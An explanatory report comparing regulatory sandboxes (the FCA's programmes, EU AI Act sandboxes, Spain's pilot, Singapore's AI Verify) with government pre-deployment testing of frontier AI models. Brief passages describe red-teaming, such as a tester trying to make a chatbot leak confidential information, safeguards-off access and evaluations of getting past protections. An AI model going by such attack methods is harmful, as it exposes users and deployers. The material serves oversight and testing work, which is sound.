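# Regulatory Sandboxes and Government Pre-Deployment Testing of Frontier AI Models Compared

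## What a regulatory sandbox does and what a pre-deployment test does

In both regulatory sandboxes and pre-deployment tests, a government body examines an AI product or model before it goes into general use. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a company tries a product under a regulator's supervision and receives guidance, protection from penalties or relief from rules. In pre-deployment testing, a government body evaluates an AI model before the developer releases it. So far, governments have mostly tested frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and most of this testing has been voluntary for developers.

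In both arrangements, a company shows officials a product before putting it on general sale. In a sandbox the company runs the trial while the regulator watches, but in a pre-deployment test government staff test the product themselves.

### From financial regulation to AI

The regulatory sandbox began in finance. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed one in November 2015 and took the first applications in June 2016. Financial Reporter's *FCA unveils successful sandbox firms* carried the regulator's claim that this was a world first. The purpose was as much commercial as protective. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) ties the programme to the regulator's objective of promoting competition, and its list of hoped-for benefits includes a faster route to market and easier access to investment as well as consumer safeguards. Start-ups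 generally needed FCA authorisation before they could do regulated business, and investors were reluctant to back firms without it. A place in the sandbox gave start-ups a limited permission to run a small trial.

In the first two intakes, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 went on to test. One firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa, and every transfer arrived in under an hour. In many such trials, the FCA required the firm to guarantee customers a full refund if their money went missing. About 90% of the firms that finished a test in the first intake continued towards a wider launch, which the FCA counted as an early success. That figure comes from the regulator itself and measures progress to market, so it does not show whether the trials caught harmful products.

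Other regulators took up the idea, and many now apply it to AI. The latest worldwide count is from the Datasphere Initiative, a data policy think tank. Its *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) lists 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, out of 263 sandboxes of every kind. The count includes even programmes where AI is only one of several technologies on trial, such as Japan's general regulatory sandbox, and some that do not call themselves sandboxes. The oldest entry is a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015. Only 49 of the 90 are regulatory sandboxes. Another 23 are "operational", meaning they supply data, software or infrastructure for technical tests and need no regulator to run them, and 18 combine both types.

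The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 31 national sandboxes for AI in January 2025. The newer report counts 90 eighteen months later, but most of the increase must come from a broader count. By the newer report's launch dates, 69 of the 90 already existed at the end of 2024, and only 21 have opened since.

Regulatory sandboxes have no universally accepted definition. The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes sandboxes in which participating firms obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which grew out of a November 2025 webinar, acknowledges the lack of an accepted definition and includes sandboxes that mainly help firms understand and meet their legal obligations, such as those under the EU AI Act. The FCA's original sandbox fits this broader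 description better, because the tool it used most in its first year was a restricted licence, not a waiver.

### What happens in a sandbox

The FCA still runs its programme, and its current procedure shows what each side gives and gets.

A firm must first apply, showing that its product is new, would benefit consumers and falls within the FCA's remit, and that the firm needs the regulator's involvement to test it. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a first sift takes two to three weeks, and a full assessment by a panel of senior staff takes another eight to twelve.

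A firm that gets in then has about four weeks to prepare the trial with a case officer, using a test plan. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require clear objectives, parameters and success criteria, along with safeguards for customers. One standard safeguard is an exit plan for closing the trial at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm in the first year used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. Other safeguards depend on the product. For automated investment advice, the FCA has had a qualified human adviser review the output.

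The same stage settles the regulatory relief, a general name for any legal benefit that a participant receives. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* lists the main forms:

- restricted authorisation, which lets the firm do regulated business but only as the test plan describes;
- individual guidance on how the FCA would interpret its rules in the firm's case;
- a waiver or modification of an FCA rule that is too difficult to meet during the test;
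- a "no enforcement action" letter, in which the FCA promises not to discipline the firm over the test.

These protections are limited. The FCA cannot waive national or international law. Its letter lapses when the trial ends and covers only disciplinary action by the FCA, so the firm stays liable to its customers.

The trial normally lasts about six months and involves a limited number of real customers. Afterwards the firm has three months to submit a final report on the results and lessons, and if the test went well it can apply for full authorisation. In AI sandboxes such a document is usually called an exit report, and the sandbox authority (the regulator or ministry that runs the programme) uses it to record what the trial tested and what was learned. At the FCA the firm writes the report, so the main record of anything that went wrong comes from the party with most reason to play it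 down, though a case officer has followed the trial from the start.

### What happens in a pre-deployment test

Government testing of frontier models is newer than regulatory sandboxes. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, AI companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and within months the UK's AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun such testing. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

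A pre-deployment test starts with a voluntary access agreement, a non-binding document under which a developer lets a government institute test its models. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering evaluation before and after release and allowing tests in classified environments. Government institutes cannot examine every model, so in its first year AISI looked for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide.

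Next the developer gives the testers access to the model, typically through a connection that lets them send prompts to a version the public cannot yet use. The model itself stays on the developer's servers. Testers often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

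Testers then run capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do, especially where the harm could be large, as with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that acts without human oversight. They also run safeguard evaluations, which measure how hard it is to get past the developer's protections. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out the main techniques. The cheapest is an automated set of questions, where a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a task with several steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, domain experts probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have, for instance, only a search engine.

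AISI planned to use these techniques in tiers. The automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in capability, staff add one to two weeks of manual work. A serious finding at that stage leads to full red-teaming and perhaps uplift studies, which can take several weeks. The institute described this as an ideal end state, and its tools may well have become faster since. On that schedule, an access window of less than a week leaves time for little beyond the automated tests.

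The testers report their findings to the developer, who can act on them before launch, for example by strengthening a safeguard against a particular attack. The developer still decides whether to release the model, and could do so even after an alarming result. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it is "not a regulator", that it does not aim to designate any system as safe and that it is not responsible for developers' release decisions.

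### Models and systems

Regulatory sandboxes and pre-deployment tests usually examine different things. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a model as the trained neural network, with its architecture and its weights (the numbers set during training). An AI system is the result of building that model into an application.

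Suppose a bank builds a mortgage assistant by adding written instructions, a link to customer records, filters and a chat window to a frontier model. A sandbox trial would examine this whole system, checking whether it misstates interest rates or reveals one customer's income to another. A pre-deployment test would have examined the model alone, at an earlier stage, and might have checked whether it could find and exploit flaws in banking software. A good result in one is only weak evidence about the other. The assistant may leak data even if the model has no dangerous skills. A sandbox trial may also miss a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, because mortgage customers never ask about such things, even though the same model runs in thousands of other products.

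The line blurs somewhat in practice, since a model with software tools attached, as in an agent test, is already a simple system.

### Grades of access

What testers can find out depends on how much access the developer gives them. Four levels of access matter most, and the analysis by Charnock and colleagues suggests the following uses and drawbacks for each.

| Grade | What the tester receives | What it makes possible | Main drawback |
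| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | The model as ordinary customers use it | Checking how the released product behaves | Refusals and filters can hide what the model is able to do, and usage limits can keep samples too small |
| Safeguards-off access | A version with refusals and filters reduced or removed | A better estimate of the upper limit of dangerous capabilities | A malicious tester could misuse it |
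| Reasoning traces | The raw text that the model generates while working through a problem | Telling a refusal or a poor showing apart from real inability | The tester still cannot inspect the model's internal workings |
| Weights | The model's numerical parameters, and with them its internal activity | Retraining the model, or finding abilities and hidden behaviours that prompts miss | The greatest risk of theft or reverse engineering |

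A developer can grant these types of access separately or together. It can also grant something in between, such as letting testers retrain a model through a controlled connection without giving them the weights. Safeguards-off access is common in US government testing, and NIST states that developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models that have their safeguards off.

Specialists often classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, ranging from prompts and answers only to full sight of the internals. They don't always apply these labels the same way. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning traces as black-box access, whereas Hurel and colleagues, who build on the same scheme, count them as grey-box. It is safer to ask exactly what the developer handed over than to rely on the label.

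The bank in the sandbox example is a customer of the model's developer, so it can normally show its regulator only the parts of the model it can see itself, which may be just the public interface.

### Five questions for every case

Sandboxes and testing programmes differ so much from country to country that a comparison needs the same questions each time.

1. Who takes part, and why? Firms enter the FCA's sandbox largely because they need its permission to trade. A frontier developer that signs a voluntary agreement needs no permission to release its model, so its reasons must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the expert feedback or in good relations with the government.

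2. What can the authority see? This covers the grade of access and the time allowed, and also whether the authority looks at a model or at a finished system. Background information counts too, since results are easier to interpret if the tester knows about the training data and the developer's own tests.

3. What staff and compute does it have? Compute means the computing power needed to run tests at scale. AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and said that it could not evaluate every released model. For sandboxes, participants in the OECD webinar left open how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise trials of frontier-level systems.

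4. What follows from a bad finding? The FCA can leave a firm's restrictions in place. A testing institute without regulatory powers can warn the developer and inform its own government.

5. What does the authority publish? The FCA keeps each firm's proposal confidential, although it has published general lessons from its trials. The AI Safety Institute said that it would publish only a selection of its results and keep the details of its methods secret, so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests.

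## National sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It requires every Member State to run at least one AI regulatory sandbox, but companies can choose whether to take part. Other recent EU laws, on subjects from clean technology to cybersecurity, also provide for sandboxes. Genicot (2024), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, considers the AI Act the most ambitious of these laws, notably because it requires governments to set up sandboxes.

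The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and places few or no duties on most others. High-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants or judges whether someone can repay a loan, fall in between. Before selling such a system, its provider (broadly, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The provider carries out this assessment itself for recruitment and credit systems, and for most other uses on the Act's high-risk list. In some other cases, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. The sandboxes are mainly for companies preparing for a conformity assessment.

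### A later deadline and common rules

The Act originally gave Member States until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, and it required the European Commission to issue detailed common rules. Those rules still did not exist in April 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned that national governments therefore had to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff on their own.

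The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the deadline for each national sandbox to be operational by a year, to 2 August 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Member States may also set up a joint sandbox with their neighbours.

The Commission adopted its common rules on 10 November 2026, as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The main aim is to give companies the same procedure in every country. According to the recitals, authorities should use common selection criteria and templates, and add their own criteria only where they can justify them. They should tell applicants the terms and fees before a trial starts, and applicants may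 appeal against a rejection. Each country should recognise results from the others' sandboxes.

The new timetable is still tight for companies. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If a Member State opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies with a listed use have four months before their duties begin. The authority may take three of those months to answer an application, which could leave one month for the trial.

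### From application to exit report

Under Article 58, any provider or prospective provider of an AI system that meets the selection criteria may apply, alone or together with a company that will use the system. The authority has three months to decide, according to the amended text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the implementing regulation, applicants must also show either that the system is not yet on the market or that it has changed substantially.

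When choosing among applicants, authorities consider how uncertain the law is in each case, how much regulators would learn, how novel the system is and how the public would benefit. They may also consider how many projects they can handle. Small and medium-sized companies with an office in the EU have priority and normally pay nothing. Larger companies may have to pay what their participation costs the authority.

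The provider and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and safeguards. The plan must also cover any testing in real-world conditions. The Act sets no standard length for a trial, but the length must suit the complexity and scale of the project, and the authority can extend it.

Article 57 requires the authority to guide, supervise and support the provider during the trial. The authority explains the Act's requirements, helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the provider's countermeasures work. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority also takes part.

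The authority does not have to supply technical equipment. The recitals only encourage it to offer testing infrastructure or refer participants elsewhere, such as to EU-funded testing facilities. Genicot reviewed the AI sandboxes that data protection authorities set up before the Act and found that none of them provided technical infrastructure. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur likewise presents its sandbox as a place to examine new legal questions with the regulator's guidance.

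When a provider finishes in the sandbox, the authority writes the exit report, whereas at the FCA the firm does. The provider can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Both documents can help in a conformity assessment. Notified bodies and the market surveillance authorities that police products on the market must take them "positively" into account and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

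The exit report is not an approval, because under the recitals, leaving a sandbox gives no presumption of conformity (officials do not have to assume that the system complies). The promised faster assessment is also of little use to a provider that assesses its own system, since it has no notified body to wait for. Such a provider can still use the report as evidence if a market surveillance authority later investigates.

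Under Article 57, a provider must reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during the trial. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the testing or the provider's participation, temporarily or permanently. It must report any suspension to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The authority also keeps its ordinary enforcement powers.

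### How much relief participants get

Authorities may not impose administrative fines on a sandbox participant for breaking the Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws if the regulator responsible for them helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on compliance. The Act gives participants no general waiver from its duties, and they remain liable for any damage the trial causes to other people.

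Suppose a lender tests a credit-scoring system and follows the authority's advice on bias, but the system still treats some applicants unfairly. The lender would escape a fine under the Act, but an applicant who lost money because of the unfair treatment could still seek compensation under ordinary liability law.

Genicot doubts that the immunity has much practical effect. Most of the Act's duties, and the fines for breaching them, apply only once a provider has put a system on the market or into service. Sandbox trials take place before that, so a company that has not yet launched already has little risk of being fined. The immunity could matter more to a company testing a substantially changed version of a product it already sells. Genicot also questions whether the AI Act can limit regulators' powers under other laws, and recommends that legislators amend those laws to secure the protection.

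Real-world testing comes closer to an exemption. It lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people for a limited time without meeting most of the duties that apply after launch, because the Act does not count the test as putting the system on the market. A market surveillance authority supervises the test, and special safeguards apply. Companies can also run these tests outside a sandbox, and the Omnibus extended that option to AI in products such as medical devices. A company that wants only a real-world test therefore has little reason to join a sandbox.

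Article 59 has a provision specific to sandboxes that lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, provided that the new system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, the environment or transport safety. For example, a provider might use a hospital's old scans to train a system that detects disease. The provider must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. It may not use the processing to make decisions about the people concerned.

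### What the developer of a general-purpose model could obtain

The Act covers both AI systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). GPAI models is the Act's term for models that can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. But the sandbox articles concern only AI systems. Article 58 opens the sandboxes to providers "of an AI system", and the Act's definition of a sandbox refers to testing an innovative AI system.

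One broader recital in the implementing regulation states that any provider within the scope of the Act should be able to apply to a sandbox, which would include a developer that has only a model. But a recital cannot widen the law it introduces, and the surrounding recitals refer to AI systems. Such a developer therefore has no clear right to a place. Even if a national authority admitted it, most of the benefits would not apply.

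| Benefit | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Developer with only a GPAI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to apply | Yes, if it meets the criteria | No clear right |
| Guidance | From a national authority with powers over such systems | From a national authority that does not supervise GPAI models |
| Exit report | Can support and speed up a conformity assessment | No conformity assessment to support |
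| Protection from fines | Covers breaches of the Act | Doubtful, because the Commission issues the fines |
| Real-world testing | Available with safeguards | Not available, because the rules cover only high-risk systems |

The entry on fines reflects the division of powers between national authorities and the Commission. The Commission alone supervises GPAI models and has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Article 57 does not clearly make a national authority's guidance binding on the Commission.

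A developer could turn its model into an AI system, for instance by building a chat assistant around it. The assistant would qualify for a sandbox, but usually not a national one. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and it may open an EU-level sandbox for them. National authorities still supervise some categories, including AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

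A frontier model is more likely to enter a national sandbox as part of another company's product. For example, a bank that builds a mortgage assistant on another company's model would apply to its national authority. The Act entitles the bank to documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations, but not to the weights or a version with the safeguards turned off. The sandbox articles do not give the authority a right to demand either from the developer.

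### Spain's pilot

Spain started a sandbox before the AI Act became law. Royal Decree 817/2023, of November 2023, set up a pilot of up to 36 months in which companies would try to meet the requirements of the draft Act. The pilot was open to high-risk systems and foundation models, an older name for GPAI models. In spring 2025 the government selected 12 systems, all high-risk, in fields such as biometrics and employment.

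Each participating company applied the draft requirements to its own system with guidance from officials, then assessed its own compliance for the authority to review. The process tested the requirements as much as the products. Unlike AISI's pre-release testing, it did not require officials to measure the dangerous capabilities of an underlying model.

The pilot's most useful output so far is written guidance. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, Spain's early experience led the country's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, to publish guidelines in December 2025. They cover duties such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation, and companies other than the pilot's 12 participants can use them too. The guidelines help companies comply with the Act, but they are not evidence of how safe any particular model is.

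### Staff and resources

Article 70 of the Act requires Member States to give their authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure. The staff must include enough permanent employees with in-depth knowledge of AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, so a country could try to comply with a small team of lawyers and a few engineers.

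Many Member States have some experience of running sandboxes. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, counted 19 with a sandbox for financial technology in 2024, about 70% of the total. Limited expertise, staff and money may partly explain why the others had none. However, financial regulators usually ran these programmes, and a country may give its AI sandbox to a different authority with no such experience.

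Progress has been slow. The European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for the Omnibus. In October 2026, Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant, said Member States were still establishing their market surveillance authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). His account fits the EU's explanation, but it is one person's assessment and gives no figures for individual countries.

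Under the new rules, the Commission may provide technical support, advice and tools, and countries can pool resources in a joint sandbox. Authorities may also limit their intake to what they can handle and concentrate on a few sectors at a time. These limits make a small sandbox workable, but some companies will not get a place when they need one.

### Will companies want to join?

Participation is voluntary, so the sandboxes need to offer companies a benefit. Financial sandboxes provide only partial guidance. Ahern cites studies that link them to more venture investment, but notes that there is little empirical research on how well sandboxes work. She also identifies three features of the AI Act's sandboxes that may deter companies.

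Confidentiality is a concern because participants have to show an unfinished product to officials and perhaps to outside experts. The Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information and lets them publish an exit report only if the provider agrees. This should reassure companies, but if most participants refuse publication, the public will hear little about what went wrong in the trials.

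Companies may also see little point in a sandbox that does not relax the rules. Genicot suggests that Member States could add clauses to their own laws allowing temporary exemptions for experiments. But there is good reason not to waive the AI Act's own requirements, because its sandboxes are meant to help companies learn to meet them, and companies would learn much less from a trial that suspended those requirements. The Act is also a new law written for AI, whereas financial sandboxes helped companies whose products fitted badly with older rules.

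Ahern's third concern is that taking part in a sandbox gives companies no presumption of conformity, which they can get elsewhere. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one can claim a presumption that it meets the matching legal requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has published the reference to the first such standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management. In that area, a company gets a firmer legal benefit from following the standard than from spending months in a sandbox. For now, the sandbox has an advantage for the many requirements without a published standard and for unusual products that a general standard may not fit.

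Differences between countries could also lead companies to shop around for the most lenient sandbox, as both Ahern and the European Parliamentary Research Service warn. They wrote before the Commission adopted its common criteria and templates, which should reduce the risk. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed a non-binding Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that the Recommendation could help build a shared European culture of innovation. But authorities may still differ in staffing, and an overstretched one may be lenient because it has no time to look closely.

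## Sandboxes that supply testing tools: the UK financial regulator and Singapore

Under the EU AI Act, a sandbox authority can limit itself to guidance and supervision. Two programmes outside the EU focus on technical testing instead. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and software to try out AI products in finance. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches companies that use AI with specialist testing firms. In both programmes, private companies, not officials, run the tests.

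### The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox

The FCA opened applications for the Supercharged Sandbox in June 2025. It is for experiments before any customer is involved, whereas the FCA's original sandbox lets firms try a product on real customers.

Participants work in a secure cloud environment, and three companies supply most of the technology. The FCA said in July 2026 that NayaOne provides the platform and the chip maker NVIDIA provides computing infrastructure and AI software. For the second group of firms, Anthropic added access to its Claude models and its programming tool, Claude Code.

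According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* (2025), an information pack for the first group, each firm gets a project space with virtual machines that run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors commonly used to train and run AI models. NVIDIA's software helps firms prepare data, train an existing model further or build AI agents. Applicants estimate how much computing they will need, but the FCA does not state on its pages how much each firm gets.

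The FCA also offers synthetic and anonymised data on subjects such as fraud, consumer behaviour and digital identity. *The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox*, by the compliance consultancy ACA Group, puts the total at more than 200 datasets. A start-up with no customers of its own could, for example, run its fraud detector on artificial payments and count the frauds it misses and the honest payments it blocks. How well those counts predict its performance on real payments depends on how realistic the artificial ones are.

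To be admitted, applicants must show that their product is new, is relevant to financial services and makes substantial use of AI. They also need a realistic testing plan and a reason for using this environment rather than more general support. Participants in the first group had to record their progress and submit a final testing report with a short video demonstration. The programme does not offer regulatory relief. *Supercharged Sandbox*, the FCA's current web page for the programme, adds that taking part does not indicate FCA approval of a product.

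The FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants for the first cohort, which ran from 30 September 2025 to 9 January 2026. One of them, FinregE, worked on a system to tell firms which parts of the FCA's rulebook apply to them, based on their permitted activities. For the second cohort, from 13 July to 31 December 2026, the FCA chose 21 of 199 applicants, and the acceptance rate fell from one in six to about one in ten. This cohort includes the pension provider Scottish Widows and the charity Money Advice Trust. Its projects cover payments made by AI agents, fraud detection, AI governance, access to finance for vulnerable people and automated compliance.

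Each firm tests its own product against its own plan, and the FCA's published material describes no common test or pass mark. Firms in the first cohort applied by August 2025, started with an online training session at the end of September and had just over three months to build and test. They presented their products to regulators and industry in January 2026. One of them, the financial technology company Aveni, entered with a testing tool called Agent Assure, which stress-tests AI agents before launch and monitors them afterwards. FF News' *Aveni Proves Real-time Agent Assurance in FCA's Inaugural Supercharged Sandbox* (2026) reported that Aveni had completed its pilot and demonstrated how such checks could allow regulated firms to use agents safely.

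That is a company's announcement about its own product, and the FCA has published little to check it against. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase (January 2026) video Transcript* (2026) consists of short, enthusiastic comments from unnamed delegates and includes no error rates or failed tests. The final testing reports may contain both, but outsiders cannot read them unless the FCA or the firms publish them.

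Firms with a more mature product can move on to AI Live Testing, a separate FCA service. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* describes it as controlled deployment with real customers. When the FCA (2026) announced the service's second cohort, it also promised to publish a report on good and poor practice in financial AI later in 2026. The report could reveal common failures even if results for individual products stay private.

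### AI Verify and Singapore's Starter Kit

Singapore's programme grew out of AI Verify, a framework and set of software tools for checking AI governance. AI Verify dates to 2022 and the AI Verify Foundation to June 2023, according to *AI as a digital asset* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the two run the Sandbox together.

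The AI Verify Testing Framework is mainly a checklist of processes based on 11 principles of AI governance. For instance, it recommends that an organisation regularly test its AI for safety and possible harms. A company can show that it has a testing process without showing how often its chatbot gives a wrong answer.

For technical tests, IMDA has written separate guidance. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide to testing applications built on large language models (LLMs). It covers five risks:

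- invented or inaccurate answers;
- bias in decisions;
- undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal text;
- leaks of sensitive data;
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to get round an application's safety measures.

A company first decides which of these risks matter for its application and sets a threshold for each. It then runs output tests, which assess only the application's answers, and component tests, which check individual parts, such as the document search or the filters, to find out why an answer was bad. The company compares the results with its thresholds and decides what to fix. The foundation is gradually adding the recommended tests to Project Moonshot, its open-source testing software.

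IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool must be more accurate than a general enquiry service. This makes sense technically, but it lets a company "pass" by setting itself an easy threshold.

### The 2025 pilot

Much of the Starter Kit's practical advice came from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 16 specialist testers with 17 companies and public bodies that had deployed generative AI. About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions. Some testers worked on several applications, and two applications had more than one tester.

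Under the pilot's rules, set out in the AI Verify Foundation's main report (2025), the tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application. The application had to be in use or intended for use, and testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a person checking the output as part of the workflow. Only three used an LLM to direct an agent through a series of steps, so the pilot's findings apply more to chatbots and summarising tools than to autonomous AI.

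Testers used four main methods, often in combination.

| Method | What the tester does | Example from the pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarking | Gives the application standard tasks and scores the answers against fixed criteria | Parasoft checked code rewritten by an AI assistant against security and coding requirements |
| Red-teaming | Tries to provoke a harmful or forbidden response | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential information |
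| Test data for one application | Uses cases drawn from the application's own task | Verify AI generated questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot |
| Simulation | Creates unusual but realistic situations | Guardrails AI invented types of user for Changi Airport's chatbot |

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks.

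### A hospital project from entry to result

One of the best-documented projects involved Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore. The hospital's application summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends when the patient should come back, following US medical guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the application widely without having staff check every summary. It already scored the summaries with an off-the-shelf metric, but was not sure the score matched a specialist's judgement.

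AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting company SoftServe tested the application. The hospital chose about 100 anonymised reports, and medical experts supplied the correct answers for each. It also changed the application's instructions so that the eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, appeared in a fixed format that software could read.

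SoftServe then wrote scripts, mainly to compare the application's facts with the experts' facts and its recommendation with theirs. The scripts also checked whether the application's recommendation followed from the facts it had extracted, using medical guidelines that SoftServe had turned into code. The whole exercise took the two teams about 30 hours.

The scores are confidential, but the foundation reported that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation despite getting some facts wrong. This can happen when several criteria lead to the same advice. For example, if a patient has many polyps, one of them large, either fact alone could justify an early follow-up, so the advice would still be right if the application missed the large polyp. The same mistake could delay a needed follow-up for a patient whose only polyp is large. A test that checked only the final advice would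 miss the error in the first patient.

One possible fix was to extract the facts one at a time, which appeared to be much more accurate than asking for all eight at once. SoftServe also proposed showing the source text beside each fact so a human reviewer could check it immediately.

The test also had faults. SoftServe's code left out some edge cases in the guidelines, so an apparent error in those cases could come from the test rather than the application. The case study also acknowledges that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones.

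### What the pilot's findings are worth

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot does not show how many of the 17 applications were accurate or safe. Its published lessons are about how to test. The most common difficulty was finding or creating suitable test data, which affected 13 of the 17 projects. Most testers used an LLM to grade at least some answers, and many found that human experts had to check the grading. The foundation recommends testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output, as SoftServe did.

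Small tests can miss rare errors, which is a weakness for any application where those errors matter. If an application fails on a share *p* of prompts, and the test prompts are a random sample of those it will receive in use, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 prompts, that chance is 95% if the application fails on 1 in 100 prompts, and 3% if it fails on 1 in 10,000.

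In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimates that catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. Testers can do better than random sampling by focusing on situations where they expect failures, which is the purpose of red-teaming and simulation. But the failure rate in such a test no longer shows how often the application fails in ordinary use.

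Test results are also hard to compare. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants called for standards that would ensure two testers examining the same system get the same result, and for a scheme to accredit testers. Without these, a good result may depend partly on who ran the test.

### How the Global AI Assurance Sandbox works

In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Organisations can apply at any time.

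AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a set of slides for applicants, requires each project to add something new to the programme's existing findings, such as a new type of application or risk. The foundation then introduces the company to possible testers, and the two negotiate their own commercial terms. They have three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication.

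According to the AI Verify Foundation slides, the authorities have a limited role. The tester always runs the tests, on its own systems or the company's, because the Sandbox provides no software environment. In 2025, IMDA and the foundation were working towards paying part of the testers' fees. Participants get guidance and introductions, but no waiver of any rule and no certificate. Regulators may observe a project, but the participant can refuse.

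Test results stay with the company and its tester unless one of them asks to share them. This privacy makes it easier for a company to let outsiders look for faults, but it also means that a test could reveal a serious fault without any regulator learning of it. The published case studies describe the risks, methods and difficulties, but not the scores. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists projects from 2026, including a legal search service, a chatbot for children and an AI agent for hiring.

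### Unreleased frontier models

Neither programme has a published case of evaluating an unreleased frontier model. Singapore's rules exclude such a test because the Sandbox accepts AI applications but not the foundation models they run on. The FCA's rules do not explicitly exclude one, but applicants need a project relevant to financial services, and all the use cases the FCA describes are of that kind. Anthropic takes part in the FCA's programme as a supplier. Participants use Claude to build their products, and the FCA does not ask them, in its description of the programme, to measure Claude's dangerous capabilities.

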